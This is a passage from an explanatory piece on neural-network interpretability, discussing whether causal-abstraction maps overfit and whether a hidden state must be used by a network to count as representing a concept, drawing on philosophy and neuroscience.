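Linearity doesn't fully protect against overfitting either. In some tests by Sutter and colleagues, swaps through a linear map succeeded more often than the network answered correctly without a swap, so even the linear map may have learned part of the task.

### Replies to the theorem

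Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn this map from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. When they tested a learned map on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, most swaps failed. In another task, they couldn't find a good map for one of their algorithms even with a nonlinear network, although they knew such a map should exist.

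Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a computation is just a mapping from physical states to a program's states, almost any object computes almost anything. David Chalmers replied that the object must also have the same causal structure as the program. His reply is harder to use against the theorem, because its maps preserve causal structure, in that every allowed swap has the effect the algorithm predicts.

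They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but think this may explain very little. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child might be able to judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the results of two comparisons, we can predict success with arrows as well as faces, whereas a lookup table built from the original pictures gives us no basis for predicting anything about arrows.

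This reply makes the choice of map an empirical question. Researchers can fit φ on some inputs and test it on deliberately different ones, as the experiment with unseen names did. A perfect score on familiar inputs is then not enough to establish what a network computes. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. They expect the right restriction on the map to depend on the system and the task, so linearity may be a good rule for transformers but a poor one for small recurrent networks.

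### Whether "represents" should require use

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether a state that carries information about something also represents it. Geiger and colleagues adopt Harding's three conditions: a state represents a property in a given task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

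Representations can be wrong, and this is the best philosophical argument for requiring that a network use a hidden state before we say the state represents a concept. If a state merely correlates with check, a mismatch with the board shows only that the correlation is imperfect. But if the network uses the state to choose moves, a mismatch can explain a blunder, and it makes sense to say that the network misrepresented the king as safe. For this reason, many philosophers hold that a state's meaning comes from its causal role in the larger system. Carrying information about a concept is also too weak a requirement, since even the raw input does that.

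Neuroscience offers the strongest case on the other side. Researchers there often look for linear mappings between brain activity and the features of a computational model, partly because a downstream area could plausibly read information that a weighted sum can extract. On this view, making information accessible is itself something the brain does, and is worth describing even before anyone has found the area that reads it. Geiger and colleagues call this a decent heuristic, but note that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear mappings too permissive, while others consider linearity too restrictive.

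The philosophy of science supports this side too, if good explanations should predict what a system will do after further learning. Information that a network doesn't use now may determine what it can learn quickly later. In Liao and Cao's pendulum network, for example, the original prediction hardly depended on the energy, but an output attached later did. If representation strictly required use, the network would have begun to represent energy when the researchers attached that output, even though its hidden states hadn't changed. Harding's conditions make this less strange by tying representation to a task, so the same state can represent energy for one output and not for the other.
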